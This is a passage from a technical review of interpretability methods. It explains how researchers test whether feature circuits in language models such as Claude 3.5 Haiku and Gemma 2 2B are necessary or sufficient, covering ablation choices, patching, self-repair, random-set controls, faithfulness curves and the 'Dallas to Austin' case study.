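The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after the conversion to percentages. Suppose the normal logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and they become 2 and 1 after ablation. Averaging first gives 1.5 out of 2.25, or 67%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

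A small artificial model shows why there is often no single right setting for an ablation. Its designers compiled it from a known program that computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only each token's position. Because positions are the same in every input, the connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but necessary under zero ablation, which destroys it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

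Likewise, for the acronym prompt, setting features to zero can show that the model needs its "in an acronym" features. Replacing those features with their averages over other acronym prompts would leave most of their activity in place. This makes sense if the question is only why the model wrote these particular letters.

### Why a cross-layer feature can count twice

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to several layers, and removing its contribution from each of them as the model runs can remove too much. Suppose layer 2 of a model writes 1 in some direction, and layer 3 also writes 1, but only in response to layer 2. A CLT might represent both with a single feature in layer 1 that writes 1 to each of layers 2 and 3.

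| | Layer 2 writes | Layer 3 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Subtracting the feature's output at each layer | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Constrained patching over both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, subtracting 1 from layer 2 already reduces layer 3's output to zero, so subtracting another 1 at layer 3 makes that output negative. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this error could become quite large over many layers.

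Constrained patching solves this problem. It starts from the MLP outputs of a normal run, makes the change in every layer of a chosen range, and holds the outputs at the changed values. The model runs freely only after the last layer of the range. In the example, layer 3 can't respond to the change in layer 2, so the effect of that change isn't counted twice.

The researcher then has to choose where the range ends. A short range misses some of the feature's output, but a long one blocks the responses the test is meant to detect. For example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups of features in layer 13 and later, which can't change once the range includes them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended towards the last layer.

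Iterative patching recomputes the features within the range as the change spreads, so it includes these responses. But the activity passes through the transcoder repeatedly, so errors can build up. The method also uses the replacement model to predict how features respond, which makes it less suitable for testing those predictions. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph, but the *circuit-tracer* library uses iterative patching by default. Two researchers who report ablating the same feature may therefore have done different experiments. A PLT feature or a neuron writes to only one layer, so ablating it doesn't raise this problem.

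### The addition experiment

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features for 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98. When they suppressed the "ends in 9" features, it answered 91. The changes inside the model are more informative than these wrong answers. Suppressing either set of features weakened the features for "6 plus 9", for sums ending in 5 and for the final sum of 95, but left the features for a sum of about 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for either number's approximate size weakened the approximate-size pathway but not the last-digit pathway. General damage to the model would probably have disrupted both pathways each time, so these results are good evidence that the pathways are separate.

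Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits, because the second answer was 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

### Steering strength

How far a negative value goes beyond removing a feature depends on its size. If a researcher multiplies the activation *a* by a factor *s*, the feature's contribution to an MLP output changes by

$$(s - 1)\,a\,\mathbf{d}$$

Multiplying a feature's activation by 0 removes the feature. A factor of −1 changes the activation twice as much as removal does, and a factor of −5 changes it six times as much. Any negative factor also puts a transcoder feature in a state that never occurs in normal use, because its activation function sets weak inputs to zero and never produces a negative value.

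In the acronym experiments, suppressing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the "DAG" output at a factor of −1, but a clear effect at −5. Ameisen and colleagues explain the weak result partly by the group's size, since it contains one feature while "say D_" contains six. The group also acts indirectly, through "say DA_". This explanation is plausible, but the result at −5 shows only that a strong push against the letter A can disrupt the answer, not that "say _A" is necessary for it.

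Ameisen and colleagues often had to multiply a feature's activation by a negative number to change the output at all, and they describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the graph describes it correctly. The remedy is to report the effect at several strengths, including 0, and base any claim of necessity on the result at 0 or another uninformative value. Stronger steering can still help show what a feature promotes or suppresses.

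### Arrows that pass automatically

Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the relative change in each later feature. They used constrained patching from the ablated feature's own layer to two layers above it. The size of the change had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

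A correlation of 0.72 means the graph was a fairly good guide to which effects would be large, but it doesn't show that the graph got the sizes right. The comparison also used absolute values, so if the graph showed one feature exciting another when it actually inhibited it, that would still count as a success.

Another problem is that some of these predictions could hardly fail. An arrow from one feature to another represents the first feature's output multiplied by fixed weights. If the researcher changes that output and keeps attention fixed, the second feature's input changes by nearly the predicted amount. The match is certain if the patched range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input.

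Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the answer. Suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. If C and the answer also weaken, that is stronger evidence for the graph, because it requires the original model to respond to B as the graph predicts. The 0.72 correlation combines both kinds of effect, so a separate figure for features more than one step away from the suppressed feature would be better evidence.

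In the invented Dallas graph, for example, removing Texas should lower the output's total by 5. Of this, 2 comes from a direct arrow from Texas to the output, and would disappear almost regardless of whether the rest of the graph was right. The other 3 should disappear because "say Austin" weakens. A measured fall of about 2 would therefore be poor support for the graph, even though the output moved in the predicted direction.

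Predictions of *no* effect are useful for the same reason. In the basketball graph, the "Michael Jordan" and "sport" groups have separate paths to the answer. Suppressing either group changed the output substantially but affected the other group comparatively little, which is evidence that the paths are separate.

### Choosing the best layer

In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried several patching ranges for each group and showed the one that reduced the answer's logit most. This makes the effects look larger than they would with a range chosen in advance. If the true effect were zero and the measurements at 18 layers varied independently around it, the largest would average about 1.8 standard deviations above zero. The actual bias is probably smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results, but it is always in the direction that supports the hypothesis.

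Researchers can avoid the bias from searching for the best layer range by fixing the range beforehand, as Ameisen and colleagues did for the 0.72 result, or by choosing it on some prompts and testing it on others. If a search is unavoidable, they should run the same search on the control sets and compare the best results from each. Showing the effect at every layer also helps, since researchers can often predict from the graph where it should fade.

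### When the rest of the model compensates

A set of features that looks necessary can fail the test because other parts of the model take over when it is switched off. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with the total effect, which is how far the logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the model respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also deprives later layers of information, but it was usually smaller.

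Two responses accounted for the difference. Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 add more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Some researchers had attributed backup behaviour to dropout.

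An ablation with no effect can therefore mean two quite different things. McGrath and colleagues describe them with a simple model in which one component writes *x* and a later one responds:

| | The later component normally writes | After ablation it writes | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −*x* | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | *x* | *x* and *x* |

Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, although the component contributed to the original output only under self-repair, where it supplied all of it. Only the later component's behaviour distinguishes the two cases, which is another reason to record what happens downstream.

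*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several model families when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, from hardly any to so much that the correct answer's logit rose after the ablation, so researchers can't correct for self-repair by multiplying their results by a fixed factor.

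Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which involves no backup component at all. The model divides its final vector by a number *S* that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S′*, and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

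Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that normalisation can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. For the head they examined most closely, this amplification occurred on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

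Measuring a logit difference reduces the problem, because normalisation then changes the measurement in proportion to the difference rather than the whole logit. If the two logits differ by 3, the same 2% adds only 0.06. Rushing and Nanda also suggest freezing the normalisation, avoiding zero ablation, or changing only selected paths from a component. Freezing makes this test easier to pass, because the graph also assumes fixed normalisation. Running the test with and without freezing would show how much the result depends on it. Ameisen and colleagues' fixed attention patterns have a similar drawback, because they prevent later heads from compensating by attending to something else.

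Compensation might also explain why steering often requires such large strengths. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven open model families. The vectors that adjacent layers wrote had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing that output could make the next layer write in the missing direction instead, an effect that was strongest in the earlier layers.

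A steered feature may therefore have to outweigh the next layer's correction. Patrawala and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation and did not test it on steered features. Removing a whole layer's output also puts the model in an unusual state, and the pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

Most of this evidence is about whole layers and attention heads, so it can't establish why patching a single transcoder feature often had no effect in Chen, He and Mesgarani's tests.

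If the behaviour survives because other parts of the model compensate, the set is unnecessary but may still have produced the behaviour in the normal run. To find the substitutes, a researcher can compare how much each later component contributes before and after the ablation, then ablate those whose contribution grew, both on their own and together with the set.

### Matched random sets

Removing enough of a network's activity will damage almost any behaviour, so a large effect means little until we compare it with the effect of ablating other sets. Suppose a model's logit difference is normally 5 and falls to 1 when every unit under test is ablated. Ablating the chosen set reduces it to 1.4, which gives a circuit completeness of (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. This is strong evidence of necessity if ablating comparable random sets leaves the difference at about 4.6. If ablating random sets reduces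 it to 1.8, the chosen features matter only slightly more than random ones.

The random sets should come from features that are active on the same prompt. They should match the chosen set in number of features, layers and token positions, and in the total size of the change that ablating them makes to the residual stream. Without this last match, a set of strong features could do more damage just because ablating it changes the residual stream more. If the chosen set were no different from 99 random ones, it would do more damage than all of them about 1 time in 100.

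The kind of failure also matters. Answers of 98 and 91 to 36 + 59 are wrong but about the right size, and a generally broken model would be unlikely to produce them. Ablating the same features on unrelated prompts is a further check, because features whose removal damages everything are not specific to the behaviour.

Researchers should also compare the graph with other deliberate ways of choosing features. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) did this in *DifFRACT* for FLUX.1, an image-generation model. They tried to correct its tendency to give certain objects a particular colour, and compared interventions of matched size on three choices of features. Features from the attribution graph corrected the colour more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time.

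People judged the results without knowing which images came from which intervention. They compared each altered image with the original and answered one question by choosing a label from a fixed list. In five of the ten experiments that used this procedure, three people judged every pair, and they agreed well (Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was between 0.71 and 0.80).

These tests came from an exploratory search in which Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it led them to a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later worked. Keeping only the successes would have introduced the same bias as reporting only the best layer.

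## Testing sufficiency by keeping or transplanting the chosen features

Researchers use "sufficient" to describe the results of two different tests, and a set of features can pass either one and fail the other. In a keep test, they ablate every feature under test except the chosen ones and check whether the behaviour survives. In a transplant test, they switch on the chosen features during a prompt that doesn't normally activate them and check whether the behaviour appears.

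### Two tests with one name

The score for a keep test is circuit faithfulness. A transplant needs a different formula, because it involves two prompts. Let *x* be a prompt on which the behaviour occurs and *x′* one on which it doesn't:

$$\text{transplant score}(C) = \frac{m(x' \text{ with } C \text{ at its values from } x) - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

A score of 0 means the transplant did not change the measure, and a score of 1 means it raised the measure to its level on *x*.

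A keep test holds the features outside the set at their ablation values, while a transplant lets them work normally and respond to the change. In the invented Dallas graph, the output "Austin" receives 2 directly from Texas and 6 from "say Austin", which gets half of its own input from Texas. If a researcher keeps only Texas, "say Austin" stays at zero and the output receives 2 out of 8, a faithfulness of 0.25. If a second prompt has the same graph but names an invented town, Texas is inactive and the output receives a total of 3. Activating Texas then adds 2 directly and 3 through "say Austin", which brings the total back to 8 and gives a transplant score of 1.

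The Texas features can therefore trigger the answer in a model already set to name a capital, but most of the steps from them to the answer lie outside the chosen set. A successful transplant shows that the behaviour can be controlled through the transplanted features, but a keep test is needed to check whether the set contains the whole mechanism.

Even a perfect transplant score doesn't show that the model normally uses the transplanted features to produce the answer. If a researcher added the output vector for "Austin" to the residual stream after the last layer at high enough strength, the model would answer "Austin" to any prompt. Features that promote a particular word can have the same effect if the researcher sets them high enough. Redundancy causes a less obvious problem. If either of two features is enough for a behaviour, transplanting one will produce it even if the model normally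 relies on the other.

A transplant is better evidence when the researcher sets the feature to the activation it had on the original prompt, later features respond as the graph predicts, and ablating the feature on the original prompt weakens the behaviour. Transplants are also a good way to check what a feature represents. For example, replacing Texas features with California ones changes the capital the model names.

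### What stays switched on in a keep test

A keep test supposedly removes everything outside the set, but in practice researchers always leave something running. Suppose the chosen set in the Dallas graph is Texas and "say Austin", and the researcher ablates "say a capital". The score depends on how they treat the error nodes and the kept features:

| Treatment | "Say Austin" | Output | Faithfulness |
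|---|---|---|---|
| Error nodes ablated, kept features recomputed | 2.4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Error nodes left on, kept features recomputed | 4 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Kept features held at their recorded values | 6 | 8 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row is very weak evidence that the kept features are sufficient, because the test holds "say Austin" at its recorded value. A third of that feature's input originally came from "say a capital", and fixing the value preserves this contribution even after the researcher has ablated "say a capital". Any set that includes everything with a direct arrow to the output would pass such a test. The test should therefore recompute the kept features' activity from whatever remains.

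Other parts of the model can raise the score too:

| Left intact | How it raises the score | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | It moves information to where the set needs it | Ablate attention outputs as well, or state that the result assumes them |
| Error nodes | They supply what the features miss | Repeat the test with error nodes ablated |
| Early layers | Later features get the right input whether or not the set contains its causes | Test the whole set on prompts that share the relevant words |
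| Features common to all the prompts | Their average values are close to their normal ones | Take the averages from general text |
| Normalisation | It amplifies whatever remains | Freeze it at its original values |

Subtracting the score of the fully ablated model removes what the intact parts contribute alone, but not what they contribute together with the chosen features. For example, Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons relied on working attention heads. A neuron that marks "parents" as plural is of little use until attention carries that information to the position where the model predicts the verb. The circuit's score therefore includes the contribution of attention heads outside the circuit.

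Features common to all the prompts are easy to overlook because the researcher's choice of data hides them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must remember whether a variable in a program holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, though the name differs between pairs. If the researcher ablates units by giving them their values from the other prompt in the pair, the part of the model that copies the name keeps working even when it is left out of the circuit. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores this way but found the circuits unsatisfying, so they instead replaced ablated activity with averages over the model's general training text.

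### Marks and colleagues' circuits

The work by Marks and colleagues that supplied the standard faithfulness formula also shows how these choices affect the result. They looked for circuits of autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement. They scored each feature with integrated gradients and kept those above a threshold, so a lower threshold gave a larger circuit. They tested each circuit on sentence pairs not used to find it, setting everything outside the circuit to its average value at that position in the task's sentences.

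| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that preserved more than half of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed for half | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Size of the circuit they interpreted | 86 nodes | 223 nodes |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The first two rows are averages over the four kinds of sentence. The interpreted circuits are for one of the harder kinds, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb ("The girl that the teacher sees"). Two choices bias the comparison with neurons in favour of features. Marks and colleagues counted the entries of a layer's output as neurons, and Arora and colleagues later found that this makes circuits about 100 times larger. Marks and colleagues also treated the autoencoder's error at each point as a node that a circuit could include. An error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more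 information than a neuron, and nobody can interpret it.

Marks and colleagues recognised that this was unfair and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach, whatever its size. Removing only the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Much of the apparent sufficiency of these feature circuits therefore depends on activity that no feature describes.

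The score of 0.21 is partly due to Marks and colleagues wanting a circuit small enough to label by hand. They adjusted the threshold until they had a small circuit that scored above 0.2. In their plausible account of this circuit, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start and end of the intervening clause, and later ones promote the matching verb form. But with only these nodes working, the model loses about four-fifths of its preference for the right verb. The score is also raised by including error nodes in the circuits and by not testing the first third of each circuit.

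Necessity was much easier to establish than sufficiency. Ablating only a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the behaviour, even with every error node left in place. So a few features can be indispensable to a behaviour that also depends on hundreds of others.

### Why Anthropic did not run this test

Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the model's behaviour survives when only the features in their simplified diagrams are kept. The diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary features, so the test would fail for a reason they already knew. They measured sufficiency only for larger objects, such as the whole replacement model.

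They leave finding a principled way to reduce a graph to its interesting parts, and to measure what this loses, to future work. One approach they suggest is to take a family of prompts and exclude the features present on all of them. A keep test that uses averages from such a family does roughly this, because it leaves the common features on.

A low score wouldn't refute a diagram, for the reason they give, but the score would still be informative. A researcher could run the test once with the boring features ablated and once with them kept. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 would mean the diagram contains nearly everything specific to the prompt, while a rise to only 0.3 would mean it is missing something its makers hadn't noticed.

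### Searching for conditions that fix the output

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, searched directly for sufficient conditions. A condition in their method is a unit from the attribution graph (they call it a neuron) together with a value at which to hold it. They take a prompt, make altered versions of it by deleting or replacing words, and define the precision of a set of conditions as

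$$\text{precision} = P\big(\text{same output as on the original prompt} \mid \text{units held at their values}\big)$$

where the probability is over the altered prompts. A set counts as sufficient if its precision is at least 0.9. The search goes through the units in order of their contribution to the output and keeps each one that raises the precision. Once the set reaches 0.9, the search tries to drop its members one at a time.

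On Gemma 2 2B, the method needed an average of 1.5 units to classify the sentiment of film reviews and 2.8 to complete factual statements, with a precision of about 92% on both. Holding the three highest-ranked units from the ordinary attribution graph gave a precision of 46% and 48%. Holding ten lowered the first figure to 31% and barely changed the second (50%). Yu and colleagues set the search to stop only when precision reaches 90%, so a result near 92% is to be expected. The small size of the sets and the poor performance of the ordinary ranking are more informative. Evidently, a unit's large contribution to an output doesn't mean that holding the unit will preserve the output.

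These are transplant results, since the rest of the model keeps working. They also depend on strong steering, because the search holds each unit at 6.5 times its highest activation on the altered prompts. Yu and colleagues chose this factor by trying several, and they warn that too high a value can reduce the method to finding one neuron's preferred output. They also tuned the steering strength for the ordinary graph's units, so strength alone doesn't explain why their own sets did better. But 6.5 times the maximum is far outside a feature's normal range, so the result is poor evidence of what the feature does at normal strength. Knowing the precision with nothing held fixed would also help, because some alterations may leave the answer unchanged.

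In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues found units that support Chinese output on four Chinese prompts, then held them fixed while the model completed English ones. A language detector classified 89.4% of the completions as Chinese, compared with 60.4% for prompting and 14.8% for units from the ordinary graph. The units can therefore switch the model's output to Chinese. Ablations on Chinese prompts would be needed to test whether Gemma also uses them to answer those prompts in Chinese.

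### Inferring the missing features

Cluster resampling changes the keep test in a different way. Instead of replacing the omitted features with uninformative values, it tries to infer their values from the kept ones:

1. Record the activity of all features on every token of the training text.
2. Find the tokens on which the kept features had nearly the same values as on the current prompt.
3. Give the omitted features the values they had on one of those tokens.
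4. Measure how far the model's prediction has moved, and average over several tokens.

Under cluster resampling, the prediction hardly changes if a few features are enough to infer the others. In a test on a tiny model with 216,000 parameters, which predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, the method produced circuits about half the size of those from ordinary ablation. In one example, the circuit needed 20 features with cluster resampling and 59 with zero ablation, for a similar change in the prediction (average KL divergences of 0.20 and 0.18 per layer).

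These smaller circuits may carry enough information to infer the other active features without being enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour needs both A and B, and the two are always active together. An ordinary keep test gives A alone a score of 0, because B is off. Cluster resampling draws on other tokens where A was active, which switches B back on. A is then counted as sufficient, although it produces nothing without B. This is reasonable if the aim is a short description from which a reader can infer the rest, but the result is not a full list of the features that produce the behaviour.

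The test was lenient in two other ways. It changed one layer at a time and reset the activity before changing the next, so errors could not build up. One version also matched tokens by their position in the text, which recovered information about position without needing features for it. The method is also slow because it has to search the recorded activity of the whole training set, and this would be a serious obstacle for a large model.

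### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new models whose circuits would be small from the start. They forced most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models, so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the aim as finding a circuit that still works when the rest of the model is removed, and without which the model fails.

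The tasks were 20 simple choices in Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, Gao and colleagues trained a mask that switched units on or off, aiming for both a low task loss and a small circuit. They compared the smallest circuits that reached a given loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating the circuit while leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed the necessity test as well as the sufficiency test.

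The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. A simplified circuit for counting nested brackets has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than a good score on the task used to find it.

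Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions of text. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

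They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with translators that convert between its activity and that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. This transplant shows that the translated signal can control the dense model, but not that the dense model has the same small circuit.

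### When a circuit passes because the search made it pass

Gao and colleagues trained their masks on nearly the same quantity that the keep test measures, so a mask can score well without providing a good explanation. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a replication on short English stories. The main result mostly held up, as sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. The author then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

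The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled it from parts that do other things. One commenter on the post explained that many important units in a large network have effects that partly cancel out, so a search can get almost any output by choosing which ones to remove.

Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. One node was negative for female names in the pruned model but positive for male names in the original. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. Normalisation also helped the circuits score well by amplifying the few contributions left after pruning. Freezing normalisation at its original values made the circuits needed for a given loss much larger.

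The problem was clearest on new prompts. The full model chose correctly between "him" and "her" on 89% of prompts that named two people of opposite genders and 81% of prompts that named two people of the same gender. Of 100 searches run only on opposite-gender prompts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts. They apparently chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender, whereas the full model must have used the first person's gender.

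These results don't transfer directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits. The replication used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. The author thinks in hindsight that replacing activations with their averages might have given more faithful ones, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. The author also expects attribution graphs to suffer less, because pruning a graph doesn't directly optimise the model's loss, but wants someone to check. The commenter suggests ablating many random or deliberately awkward subsets of the units outside the circuit, instead of always ablating all of them. A circuit that works only because of one particular pattern of cancellation should then fail.

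### Reporting a curve

A single faithfulness score depends heavily on the size of the feature set, which the researcher chooses. That choice can change which method looks best, as it did when Chen, He and Mesgarani compared ranking methods in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*. Plotting the score against set size makes it harder to hide a convenient choice.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is a good example to follow because it measured both sufficiency and necessity. It tested every circuit size from 1 to 50 neurons on each of 16 prompts from simple stories. At 20 neurons, faithfulness averaged 1.01 and reached at least 0.95 for 14 prompts. Ablating the same neurons left a median of 12% of the target word's probability, but more than 20% for 5 of the 16 prompts. On some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the answer, but removing the answer required ablating a much larger one. This suggests that other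 neurons could produce the same word, which faithfulness alone would not have shown.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) found that as circuits in image models grew, their accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as they came to include features that supported other answers. Choosing the peak and reporting its accuracy on the same data would exaggerate the result, for the same reason that choosing the best layer does.

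A circuit should be compared with random sets on the same graph, and outperforming them is only a minimum requirement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all of its random sets.

Here is an example report, with invented numbers, for a graph with 2,000 active features. Each faithfulness column uses its own fully ablated baseline.

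| Features in the set | Faithfulness | With error nodes also ablated | Random sets | Circuit completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 (all) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Suppose the researcher labelled 30 features. Ablating them removes three-quarters of the behaviour, but keeping only those 30 preserves one quarter. Preserving 90% takes about 300 features, more than most people would label by hand. The third column never rises above 0.60, so 40% of the behaviour depends on error nodes however many features the researcher adds. Publishing only the 0.90 from the fourth row, next to a diagram of the 30 labelled features, would be very misleading even though the number is correct.

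To produce such a table, the researcher should fix the set sizes in advance, rank the features on one group of prompts, and test them on another. The spread across prompts matters as well as the average, because an average of 0.6 could mean that the set partly works on every prompt or works fully on some and fails on the rest. The most important point to mark on the curve is the size of the set that the researcher actually explains.

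## Two worked cases: naming a state capital and planning a rhyme

The two best-known attribution graphs explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku names a state capital and how it finds a rhyme. Both come from the second of Anthropic's March 2025 papers. Other groups have since repeated the analyses on open models and added controls that the original experiments lacked.

### The graph for "Austin"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. The graph contained both routes:

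- "Dallas" → Texas → "say Austin"
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin"
- "Dallas" → Austin directly, without Texas

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before they ran any interventions, so they couldn't adjust a group to fit the results. But they chose this prompt because the method worked on it. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published cases a biased sample.

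The researchers then suppressed each supernode by setting it to a negative multiple of its original activity. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model wrote something that wasn't a capital. This is good evidence that the place and the request for a capital affect "say Austin" separately. It is weaker evidence that the features are necessary, because the researchers made their activity negative instead of setting it to zero.

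To find features for another state, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. This gave a matching graph, with California features in place of the Texas ones. They then suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to some places outside the United States needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those places fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

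A swap combines two tests, since suppressing the Texas features helps test whether they are necessary, while activating the California features is a transplant. The answer "Sacramento" is mainly evidence for the transplant, because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce the injected state's capital.

"Dallas" was still in the prompt during the swap, so the direct path from "Dallas" should still have been pushing towards Austin, but the injected state outweighed it. None of these experiments blocked the direct path alone, so we still don't know how much each path contributes in a normal run.

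### The same step in other models

The Texas step appears in Gemma 2 2B as well as Haiku. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report a Gemma graph for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which also has a path through Texas alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a search for the intermediate place on 100 questions of this kind, half about US states and half about countries. An automatic labelling method found a supernode for it in 97 cases. In two of the other three, people found suitable features that the method had missed. These results show only that the features are in the graph, not that the model needs them.

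Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using neurons. They kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six clusters:

| Cluster | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
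| Say Austin | 3 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |

The clusters match Anthropic's categories, which is striking given the different model and unit of analysis. However, some of the match comes from selection, because the researchers knew the categories when they picked 23 of the 257 neurons. The labels are also imprecise, since one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, according to its description.

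They multiplied each cluster's activity by a single number between −4 and 4. Every cluster except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the clusters' labels. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states. The "state" neurons had also passed the attribution threshold, so passing it did not guarantee an effect on the top answer.

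A second experiment, on a single neuron described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", gives cleaner evidence of necessity. Arora and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activity by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most questions, some of these values changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". None of the values were negative, so the result didn't depend on reversing the neuron's activity. On those questions, the model seems to need this neuron to get from the state to its capital. The experiment doesn't test the earlier step, from the city to the state.

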